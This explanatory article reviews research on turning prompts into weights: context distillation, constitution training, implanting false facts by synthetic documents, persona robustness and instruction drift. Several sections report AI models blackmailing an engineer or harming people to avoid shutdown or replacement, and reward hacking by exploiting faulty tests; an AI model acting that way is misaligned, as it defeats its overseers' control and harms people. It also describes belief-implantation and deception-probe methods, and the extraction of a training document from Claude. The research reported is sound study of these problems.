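In the earlier two-token example, the token with a = (1, 0) needed δ = (0, 1), and the token with a = (0, 1) needed δ = (1, 0). A matrix that swaps the two entries of a vector gives both results exactly. A third token with a = (1, 1), which the prompt doesn't change, needs δ = (0, 0), but the swap would give it (1, 1). The best compromise gives the three tokens (−1/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3) and (1/3, 1/3), which is wrong for all of them. With longer vectors, a matrix can fit more tokens before such conflicts arise.

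Mazzawi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. Gemma has no separate place to add the vector, so they folded it into another weight matrix. They used five or ten examples for most tasks:

| Task | Original model, with the prompt | Patched model, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| French word to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
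| Spanish word to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recall from 8 new key-value pairs | 100% | 99% |
| Recall from 32 new key-value pairs | 100% | 91% |

The translation scores measure how similar the model's word is in meaning to the correct one, so 92.7% does not mean that it translated 92.7% of the words correctly. The results on capitals are more informative, because the answers had to match exactly and the test countries were not among the examples. The model already knew most of the capitals, but it gave far fewer of them with the patch than with the instruction.

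The key-value task tests whether a patch can store new information, in this case a small dictionary defined in the prompt. Mazzawi and colleagues built the patch with questions such as "the value of M["key"] is", then asked for the same values in other words, such as "what is stored in M under the key". Accuracy fell on the reworded questions from 91% to 42.7% with 32 pairs and from 100% to 83.3% with four, but stayed at 100% with one or two. They attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the patch had partly stored answers to particular forms of question.

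### What the weights keep and what they lose

Distillation trains the student to match replies, so the student doesn't have to store the prompt's wording. It could learn to answer in French without being able to repeat the instruction. A developer who wants the wording in the weights has to train for it. *SHINE* (2026) does this by training a hypernetwork partly to produce adapters that let the model reconstruct the original text.

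Training a student to match a prompted model's replies can also leave the scope of an instruction unclear. If none of the training requests concern law, "Answer in French" and "Answer in French, except on legal questions" produce almost the same replies and therefore almost the same student. A system prompt would make the exception explicit, but the student's behaviour on legal questions depends on how its training generalises.

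A system prompt applies only where a developer includes it, but a merged weight change applies to every conversation. In preliminary tests by Bhargava and colleagues, models were more likely to bring up news without being asked if it had recently been baked into their weights. The merged change is also harder to turn off than a prompt. A developer who has kept a LoRA adapter separate can unload it to get the original model back, but one who has merged it and discarded the original would have to train again. Snell and colleagues report that distilling a new instruction can overwrite an old one.

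Restoring a prompt after distilling it into a model can also make the model perform worse. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested distilled models with and without the original prompts. In eight of 14 set-ups, the models did worse with the prompt. Restoring it reduced Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on medical questions from 74.8% to 65.3%, and the model gave wrong answers to 15.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without the prompt.

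The corresponding figure in the game FrozenLake was 41.2%, but this exaggerates the effect. The model's moves were partly random, and it played each game once with the prompt and once without. It won 52.6% of games with the prompt, so if the two results were unrelated, chance alone would have turned about 47% of its wins without the prompt into losses with it. The fall in its overall win rate, from 63.8% to 52.6%, is a fairer measure.

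This can happen because the training objective compares the student with the teacher only when the student has no prompt, so nothing controls what the student does with one. Wang and colleagues added a term that keeps the student's prompted replies close to its unprompted ones. Llama-3.2-3B then scored 74.7% without the prompt and 75.3% with it. However, the added term can remove the benefit of a prompt that still helps. In one game, it lowered the win rate with the prompt from 86.5% to 70.1%. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

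Bhargava and colleagues had found the reverse, that adding a baked prompt again often improved performance. They trained small adapters on different tasks, while Wang and colleagues changed all the weights. Neither training objective controls the effect of adding the prompt again, so a developer would have to test each case.

Prompt conversion can also affect unrelated tasks. Bhargava and colleagues found that baking in examples for one benchmark lowered accuracy on others by at most 3.4%. Ye and colleagues found that a model distilled on a safety prompt kept its medical accuracy better when it trained on its own replies. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own replies when they distilled a medical prompt into it, but its accuracy at recognising harmful content still fell substantially.

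Later conversions may interfere with earlier ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training one fact into a model and then adding ten more. When the later facts were trained as repeated statements, the model correctly answered fewer than 10% of questions about the first fact, regardless of how it had learned that fact. Training the later facts on varied examples preserved the first fact much better. Traces of the first fact often remained after the model stopped answering questions about it correctly, and the original statement was still more likely than before training.

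### Training on specifications and constitutions

AI developers also want models to follow documents much longer than a typical prompt. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution, each describing how the company's models should behave. According to Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's constitution is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times as long as the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5.

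OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec is written mainly for people and that no single method teaches all of it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* says that it is written mainly for Claude and has a central role in training. Both companies acknowledge that their models may not always behave as the documents describe.

An earlier version of *Claude's Constitution* describes Anthropic's older method, which used a shorter set of principles in two phases of training. First, the model criticised and revised its own replies according to the principles, and Anthropic trained it on the results. Then, in reinforcement learning, an AI system used the principles to judge which replies were less harmful.

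Some of Anthropic's newer training closely resembles context distillation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking unethical actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training it on about 10,000 replies in which an assistant passed up similar opportunities reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. They then generated replies with an extra instruction about ethics in the system prompt and removed that instruction before training. The best instruction brought the rate down to about 3%. Both sets of replies showed the right action, but those written with the instruction included more reasoning about why it was right.

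In a third dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical problems. Claude rewrote each reply with the relevant part of the constitution in its context, and the training data left out that constitution text. This worked about as well with far less data. Skipping the rewriting step raised misbehaviour to 19%. The Open Character Training study uses a related approach to train personas from short written descriptions.

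Training on example replies, like distillation, leaves it uncertain how broadly the model will apply a behaviour. Training on documents that explain the reasons for the behaviour can reduce that uncertainty. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama base model on generated documents about different specifications. One specification explained a set of cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy's answers favoured cheaper art and transport, while the second's took more pro-American positions on politics.

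Li and colleagues also tested this in scenarios where an AI agent could harm people to avoid being replaced. Training on documents about a specification, then fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14% respectively. With much more data, this second method did about as well as the first on Qwen3-32B.

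Training on documents doesn't always have such broad effects. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, and another copy on documents about AI systems behaving badly. The two copies differed on questions close to the documents, but hardly at all when acting as agents. This result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because the documents described fictional scenarios rather than a specification, and OpenAI left out the later safety training. It suggests that the content of the documents and the training that follows both matter.

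### How much of the text the model retains

Kutasov and colleagues taught models the constitution by synthetic document finetuning, using many generated documents about its contents. They also turned the same material into chats in which a user asked about Claude's values and the assistant explained them. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and invented less than models trained on the chats. The researchers suggest this is because a model learns facts mainly from documents in pretraining, whereas the chats might teach it that the assistant makes things up when asked about itself.

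Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to give better answers to open questions about their values and to blackmail less often, although a model could recite the constitution without following it. The best mixture of documents and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories were specifically about blackmail.

Evidence that a model can retain the wording of a training document came from outside Anthropic in late 2025, when Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a document of about 14,000 tokens describing its character and values. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that Weiss regenerated one response ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthetical remark. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* reports that Anthropic's Amanda Askell,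 lead author on the 2021 context distillation paper, confirmed that the document was real and that Anthropic had used it in training.

Ten matching responses show that the model had stored a stable text, but it could have repeated the same errors each time. Particle.news' *Anthropic Confirms Claude 4.5 ‘Soul’ Text Came From Internal Training Guide* reports that Askell considers such extractions mostly faithful but not always accurate. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 is more than twice as long as the text Weiss recovered, but Anthropic was still revising the document, so this difference doesn't show how much the model had forgotten.

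Even a model that has learned the text well may not apply it to itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. Adding high-quality examples of the assistant following the constitution did not close the gap, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

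## Which holds up better when the model is challenged?

Context distillation can train a model to reply without a prompt much as it did with one. The prompted and distilled versions may still respond differently when a user says an answer is wrong or tells the assistant to drop the act.

Studies comparing prompts with training under this sort of pressure have had conflicting results. Trained behaviour held up better in experiments with false facts and with small character-trained models. In an experiment with GPT-4.1, though, a two-sentence prompt kept the model in a role at least as well as fine-tuning did.

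### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B treat 24 false claims as true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Here, a model "believes" an implanted claim to the extent that it treats the claim like something it learned in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues call this extent belief depth. They measured it by checking whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim under scrutiny, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for true statements.

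They sorted the claims by how plausible they were:

- Events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
- Earlier events that could have happened but did not, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
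- Egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law (the real law is an inverse square).

For each claim, the researchers prepared a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. To implant the claim by prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts, as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. They also tried AlphaEdit, a mechanistic editing method that changes selected weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F.

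The remaining method was synthetic document finetuning. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. Slocum and colleagues then trained Llama on these documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

### Using the claim without being asked about it

A model could learn to say "450°F" when asked about cakes without using that claim anywhere else. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues asked for code for a smart oven, a web page with a baking recipe, temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and so on how hot they run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one.

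Prompting and document training both did well on these tests, although the egregious claims were harder to implant. The model trained on the false claim about gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Mechanistic editing did poorly. It works on single associations, and each of these claims came with many connected details.

With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document hardly changed answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers to indirect ones. Lampinen and colleagues saw something similar when they added written-out inferences to their training data. A model seems to use a trained fact more widely when training presents that fact in many ways.

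### Scrutiny and debate

Up to this point, the prompt and the documents had done about equally well. Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models. In one test, they added an instruction telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they gave the model a passage containing the claim and asked what was wrong with it. They also had Claude argue against the claim over four turns, pointing out the contradictions it led to.

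Prompted models abandoned the false claim much more often than document-trained models did. Telling the models to reason from first principles substantially lowered prompted models' agreement with the claim, but only slightly lowered that of document-trained models. In the debates, prompted models often abandoned the claim, while document-trained models often argued back, citing details from their training documents.

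Extra reasoning didn't help the trained models recognize that the implanted claims were false. Slocum and colleagues implanted six such claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, it mentioned that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. It switched positions partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. Slocum and colleagues raise the possibility that this is only because current training doesn't teach models to question what they have learned.

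Egregious claims stayed brittle even after document training. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Across the 24 claims, the probability the original model gave to the false answer predicted how well document training would work, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation on most measures.

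The odds used earlier for French and English suggest why prompted beliefs are easier to dislodge. Suppose the odds of a model answering 450°F rather than 350°F are 1 to 1,000, and a convincing prompt raises them to 100 to 1. If a challenge leads the model to disregard the prompt, the odds return to 1 to 1,000. Document training might also produce odds of 100 to 1, but the model would have no text to disregard. To discount the training, it would have to identify which of its facts came from the false documents. Slocum and colleagues found that their trained models could rarely name the implanted claim when told that one existed, though they often stated it when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs.

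### Two kinds of probe

Slocum and colleagues also trained a standard probe on the models' activations for 200 general-knowledge questions to separate true answers from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the correct version as false, except for the most egregious claims.

A standard probe can classify a prompted claim as true even if the model abandons that claim when challenged in a debate. The probe only measures whether the claim's activations are closer to those of ordinary truths or ordinary falsehoods along one direction. They could differ from both along another direction.

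An adversarial probe is trained to find such a difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted claims were true, the probe could not succeed just by detecting which claims came from synthetic documents.

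A made-up example shows how the probes can disagree. Suppose each statement's activations are two numbers, which are (1, 0) for ordinary truths, (−1, 0) for ordinary falsehoods and (1, 0.5) for implanted falsehoods. A standard probe can separate the ordinary statements by the sign of the first number, so it classifies the implanted falsehoods as true. An adversarial probe can learn to subtract four times the second number from the first, which gives 1 for ordinary truths and −1 for both kinds of falsehood.

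The adversarial probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed the claims implanted by training on documents when they concerned events after the training data ended, and it missed three of the five about earlier events. For these plausible claims, the probe found no simple direction that separated the falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

A probe can detect a claim for reasons other than the model disbelieving it. Slocum and colleagues found that the adversarial probe relied on features related to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a statement sounds. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than web pages do, and the probe may have been picking up traces of this.

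### Training a model to pretend

The change to the weights does not by itself explain why document training works. In a further experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations that assumed the false claim, with a system prompt saying that the claim was false and that the assistant must pretend otherwise. When they removed the system prompt for the test, the model again treated the claim as false. Similarly, when Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on French answers with a prompt asking for French, the model did not learn to answer in French by default.

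Labelling the documents as false was much less effective. Slocum and colleagues began each document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something untrue. This made the egregious claims harder to implant but had little effect on the others. The models could identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked, yet training on them still changed the models' answers.

A model that gives false answers might therefore have learned to believe the claim or only to play along with it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that document training does not settle which of these happened. Researchers still have to test what the model believes, using the same imperfect tests they would use on any other model.

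### Training a character

Unlike a single fact, a persona can include a tone, a set of values and a way of describing itself. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 personas into each of three small chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). The personas included sarcastic, poetic, loving, sycophantic and deliberately harmful assistants.

The pipeline works as follows:

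1. The researchers write a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person, such as one about finding thoughtful ways to bring humour into serious topics.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers many prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answers the same prompts without it.
3. Direct preference optimisation trains the small model to prefer the larger model's replies to its own.
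4. The resulting model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as letters, diary entries and encyclopedia-style biographies. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself.
5. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts produces the final model.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of context distillation, and Maiya and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 introspection. Together, the two stages use about 14 million tokens per persona.

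In a test of whether training had changed the default, models chose between two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and acted out their choice without naming it. Another model judged from the reply which trait had been chosen. Before training, the three models ranked about 150 traits quite differently, with an average correlation of 0.44 between their rankings. After training on the loving persona, the correlation was 0.87.

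### Eight ways to say "drop the role"

Maiya and colleagues then compared the trained models with two methods that produce the same personas with less compute: activation steering and a system prompt containing the constitution. They added one of eight instructions to each of 500 user prompts. Some instructions were to reply in a way that felt true to the model's "real identity". Others were to use a neutral tone, or the style of a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

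They trained a classifier to identify which of the 11 personas had produced a reply, and measured its success with the F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of replies labelled sarcastic that came from the sarcastic model, with recall, the share of that model's replies that the classifier labelled sarcastic:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision is 80% and recall is 50%, F1 is about 0.62. A high score here means the persona was still recognisable after the model was told to drop it.

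System prompts were especially brittle, and the models often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants. Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Training gave the highest scores on average, and the full pipeline scored higher than distillation alone.

Another test used an ordinary reply as the challenge. The original model answered a user's prompt, and a trained model then had to continue the conversation when the user said "Tell me more." The earlier reply gave it an example of the old assistant's style to follow. The table shows how recognisable the persona was in the second reply, and how often a judge found the fully trained model's replies more coherent than those from the other methods:

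| Model | Second-turn F1, distillation only | Second-turn F1, full training | More coherent than prompting | More coherent than steering | More coherent than distillation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 89.2% | 78.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 93.4% | 94.4% | 75.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 56.5% | 82.1% | 87.9% |

The second-turn test shows that introspection adds something to distillation, but it didn't include a prompted model. The coherence results also need some caution because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the replies used for distillation, and it may have scored replies higher when they resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges could introduce bias and circularity, and that all their trained models had fewer than ten billion weights.

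Averaging over all eight instructions also counts two different results as robustness. A model that stays sarcastic when asked to reply in whatever way feels most like itself is probably sarcastic by default, while one that stays sarcastic when asked to be neutral has failed to follow a reasonable request.

### A two-sentence prompt that held

In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a set of 30 test items that measure how fully a model takes on a persona. Its two main scores run from 0 to 1. Persona-adoption depth measures how consistently the model identifies as the character, including when someone asks it to step out of the role. Value drift measures how much the persona changes the model's behaviour, mostly on harmful requests and questions about values.

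They gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in several ways. Their system prompt said that the model was Voldemort, and told it to speak in his voice and answer every later question in character. These are the scores, including one for a shorter prompt that gave only the name:

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
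| Fine-tuning tied to a cue, with the cue present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The two-sentence prompt matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on every identity measure for both the Voldemort and Stalin personas. One of these measures was resistance to pressure, tested partly by asking the model to drop any character and say who it really was. Three rewordings of the prompt also gave adoption scores above 0.9. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge changed each adoption score by at most 0.01.

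A model can adopt an identity without fully adopting its values. With examples in its context, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to advise on silencing critical journalists. Prompting with the name alone produced a higher adoption score than fine-tuning did, but less than half the value drift. A prompted Marie Curie had a high adoption score and almost no value drift, but the drift score mainly measures movement towards harmful behaviour, so it would miss most harmless changes.

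Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the personas. Its adoption score with a system prompt was 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude usually answered the identity questions rather than refusing, but it kept speaking as an assistant.

The evidence is preliminary. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, on two personas. Most configurations had only eight samples per question, though the main Voldemort comparison had 32. The results were also sensitive to wording, and one score for the cue-dependent model fell from 0.80 to zero when the researchers replaced a leading question with an open one. Their main scores use the open questions.

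A reader of the post was sceptical because Maiya and colleagues had found a large gap between prompting and fine-tuning when they tested models with adversarial prompts. The reader asked whether model size could explain the difference, since a model with 70 billion weights may follow a system prompt much better than one with eight billion.

### Does size explain the difference?

Model size probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same model behaved differently under different prompts. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the models that took on the Voldemort persona so fully in Personascope, and a system prompt could keep it in that role. When Slocum and colleagues gave the same model a system prompt about a false fact, it abandoned the fact under challenge.

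Larger models don't seem to weaken trained beliefs, either. Slocum and colleagues implanted claims in models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights and found that belief either stayed level or grew with size. *Persona Cartography* describes using a modified version of the Open Character Training pipeline on models of up to 32 billion weights, so character training isn't limited to small models. A direct test of the reader's suggestion would compare prompted and character-trained versions of one large model on both sets of challenges.

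Claude's resistance shows that a model's earlier training also matters. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character and safety training makes it harder for a prompt to replace the assistant. If so, their Claude result agrees with Maiya and colleagues, because the assistant is a trained character and the Voldemort prompt challenges it. Other training can have a similar effect. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers are much less sensitive to persona prompts than models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation.

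### Playing a role and keeping a belief

"Fine-tuning" also covers very different amounts and kinds of training. Personascope used a narrow fine-tuning run. Maiya and colleagues used two stages, and the preference training in the first stage made the model's old assistant-style replies less likely. This may be one reason their personas lasted, because an instruction to drop the role would normally bring those replies back.

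*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares light and heavy training on the same model. The study uses historical figures because we can be fairly clear about what someone like Charles Darwin would have believed. A Darwin persona should accept the false claim that light travels through an invisible "aether", which was widely believed in his time, but reject the false claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, which had already been discredited.

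After ordinary fine-tuning on a Darwin persona, Llama 3.3 70B would assert the aether theory when speaking as Darwin. When told that many experts disagreed, it stayed in character but largely withdrew the claim, explaining that physics was outside its competence. Fine-tuning would therefore pass a test of whether the model keeps its identity when challenged, but fail a test of whether it keeps the belief.

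Truth probes gave similar results. Ordinary persona fine-tuning hardly moved the activations for these false claims towards those for true statements. Open Character Training moved them further, and the effect was clearer on the 70-billion-parameter model than on Qwen3-8B. Models trained this way also defended their claims more often.

The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. When challenged, these models stood by false claims about historical atrocities roughly half the time. They defended ordinary true statements less often, so this wasn't just a general resistance to being challenged. A model given the same amount of character training changed much less, which suggests that the content of the training matters as well as the amount.

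Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track how plausible or coherent a statement sounds rather than whether the model believes it. But the probe scores helped predict which individual claims a persona would defend when challenged.

### Different challenges

The studies also used different kinds of challenge. Slocum and colleagues gave the model reasons to doubt a factual claim, and its original weights contained a well-supported alternative. Asking a model prompted to play Voldemort who it really is gives it no new evidence. The system prompt already tells it to answer every question in character, so a model that answers "Voldemort" is following its instructions.

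That instruction isn't the only thing keeping the model in the role, since the bare name still scored 0.85. But it helps explain why a model that follows system prompts closely can appear to have a deep persona. The score could be measuring obedience to the prompt, and starting a new conversation without the prompt would bring the assistant back.

A change of task can challenge a persona even when nobody objects to it. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested the models released by Maiya and colleagues on tasks that involved using software tools and ended with an email. A classifier identified the models' personas with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.94 in ordinary chat replies, but 0.29 to 0.55 in the emails. Models trained with distillation alone scored 0.18 to 0.26.

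Random guessing among 11 personas would give about 0.09, so some of the character did carry over. Part of the drop might also come from the classifier, which was trained on chat replies, or from models toning down their style in any email. Even so, a persona that persists through eight direct orders to drop it can fade when the model is given a different kind of task.

### Beliefs learned from everyday reactions

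Training can also instil a belief without stating it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, using the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. In this theory, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice, how they explain events and how they cope.

The researchers fine-tuned ten models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights, on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They trained each version on about 343 replies written from the perspective of someone who held one of six beliefs: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. The replies almost never named the belief.

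The test used 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief, and recorded which reply the model gave the highest probability. It covered five kinds of response that the training hadn't, including coping and explaining events. The trained belief's share of choices started at 16.7%, the level expected by chance, and rose by 14 to 24 percentage points in every model.

A trained-in belief can persist and also make a model give up more easily on unrelated tasks. Wu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option to factual questions. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" version assigned this option 2.7 to 5.6 times the probability that the "capable" version did. When told that an answer to a mathematics problem was wrong, it was also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to give up rather than try again.

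All the training used a system prompt describing an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When the researchers removed that prompt or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, 44% to 88% of the shift remained. This is good evidence that the belief was in the weights and that its strength depended partly on the role.

Prompts did surprisingly well in the same study. The best of five prompts for each model, which either stated the belief or described a person who held it, shifted the choices by 6.7 to 21.4 points. Prompts also reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. How closely the replies resembled the belief in meaning could explain the prompted shift, but the effect of training remained when the researchers controlled for this similarity.

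Wu and colleagues did not test long conversations or how the models respond to contrary evidence, so the study doesn't show which version would hold up better in an argument. Their closest measure was a set of questions about how the model responds to evidence against its belief. Choices on these questions moved 8 to 19 points towards the trained belief, but they left the questions out of the main analysis because 60 of the 343 training examples had asked something similar.

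### A belief that passes the tests but doesn't guide later training

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used document training to study reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Learning to reward hack can lead to emergent misalignment. A prompt saying that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent that misalignment if it is present during training. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether using documents to make the model believe the same thing would have the same effect.

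They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (about 200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. Slocum and colleagues had used a tenth as many tokens for each claim. The model passed tests adapted from *Believe It or Not*. It described reward hacking favourably, including in debates and when told to question its beliefs, and approved of its own hacked solutions.

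Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which taught the model to cheat. They measured misalignment by averaging ten scores from simulated scenarios, some involving blackmail or framing a colleague. Models without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five training runs, while the document-trained models scored worse, between 0.37 and 0.55 in four. Adding the prompt during reinforcement learning kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to cheat.

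The documents had already raised one of the misalignment scores before reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that score. The researchers suggest that the documents may have strengthened the model's existing link between reward hacking and bad behaviour, even while teaching it to say the two were unrelated.

Document training could guide later learning when it didn't have to overcome an existing link. In another experiment, the documents said that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents reasoned this way about morality much more often, while a model not trained on them did not. This resembles the difference between plausible and egregious facts, where training added a claim easily unless the model already had strong reasons to reject it.

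The study covers one model and one set of programming problems, and training on many more documents might give a different result. But it shows that a model can defend a belief in every debate and still learn from new experience as though it held the opposite belief.

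## Why a prompt's influence fades as a conversation grows

A prompt that withstands a direct challenge can still lose its effect over a long conversation in which nobody challenges it. The instruction stays at the top of the context, and the model can usually still quote it, but the other text keeps growing.

### A fixed prompt in a growing context

If an attention head divided its attention equally among all positions, a prompt of P tokens followed by t others would hold

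P/(P + t)

of the total. A prompt of 100 tokens would hold 10% after 900 more tokens and 1% after 9,900. This effect is known as dilution.

A trained attention head gives more weight to tokens whose keys match its query. Suppose each token in a 100-token prompt has an exponentiated score 20 times that of any other token. The prompt then receives 2,000/2,900, or 69%, of the head's attention after 900 more tokens, and 2,000/11,900, or 17%, after 9,900. High scores delay the dilution, but the prompt's share still approaches zero as the conversation grows if there is a limit to how far one score can exceed another.

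The decline can also be uneven. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked one attention head in LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote each reply but dropped sharply between replies. Uniform attention would have produced a smooth decline. They argue that this happens because the model's own words produce activations similar to those already in the context, while a user's words bring in different ones. They prove this only for a simplified transformer.

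### Instruction drift

Li and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving two copies of a chatbot their own system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and having them talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round they replaced the latest message with a test question, and a short program scored the answer, for example by detecting its language. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less as the rounds went on. It even began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it could pick up only from that chatbot's messages. Li and colleagues called this loss "instruction drift" and also found it in GPT-3.5.

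Newer models still drift, though by very different amounts. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, gave 11 models instructions taken from real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and checked every reply over 50 turns. A reply counted as correct only if it followed all the instructions in force:

| Instructions | Average drop in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 | Drop for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
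|---|---|---|
| One, at the start | 26% | At most 12% |
| Three, at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

Part of the drop in the last row occurs because the model has more instructions to follow at the end than at the start. Some of the other losses may have occurred because the experimenters cut off old text when a conversation outgrew a model's context.

When Canaverde and colleagues replaced an old instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even late in the conversation, but then fell faster than it had at the beginning. The models could therefore still follow an instruction in a long context if it was recent.

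In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models fictional personas and continued the conversations for more than 100 rounds. The personas faded even though every conversation stayed well inside the model's context limit, which rules out truncation as the cause. The models' answers to a personality test moved towards the answers they gave without a persona. The personas also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests at first, but as the prompt's influence weakened, the refusal rate rose towards the default held in the weights.

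A model can drift from an instruction that it can still state. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) split conversations into two branches at the same point, asking the model to state its standing rule in one and giving it the next task in the other. In 88.6% of the cases where the model broke the rule in the task branch, it could state the rule in the other. The seven models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4, and their average success rate hardly changed between turn 3 (90.9%) and turn 12 (90.0%). Gemini 3.1 Pro was an outlier, with a success rate of 62.4% overall and a fall of ten points. The samples were small, at 125 scored replies per model, and the main judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models tested.

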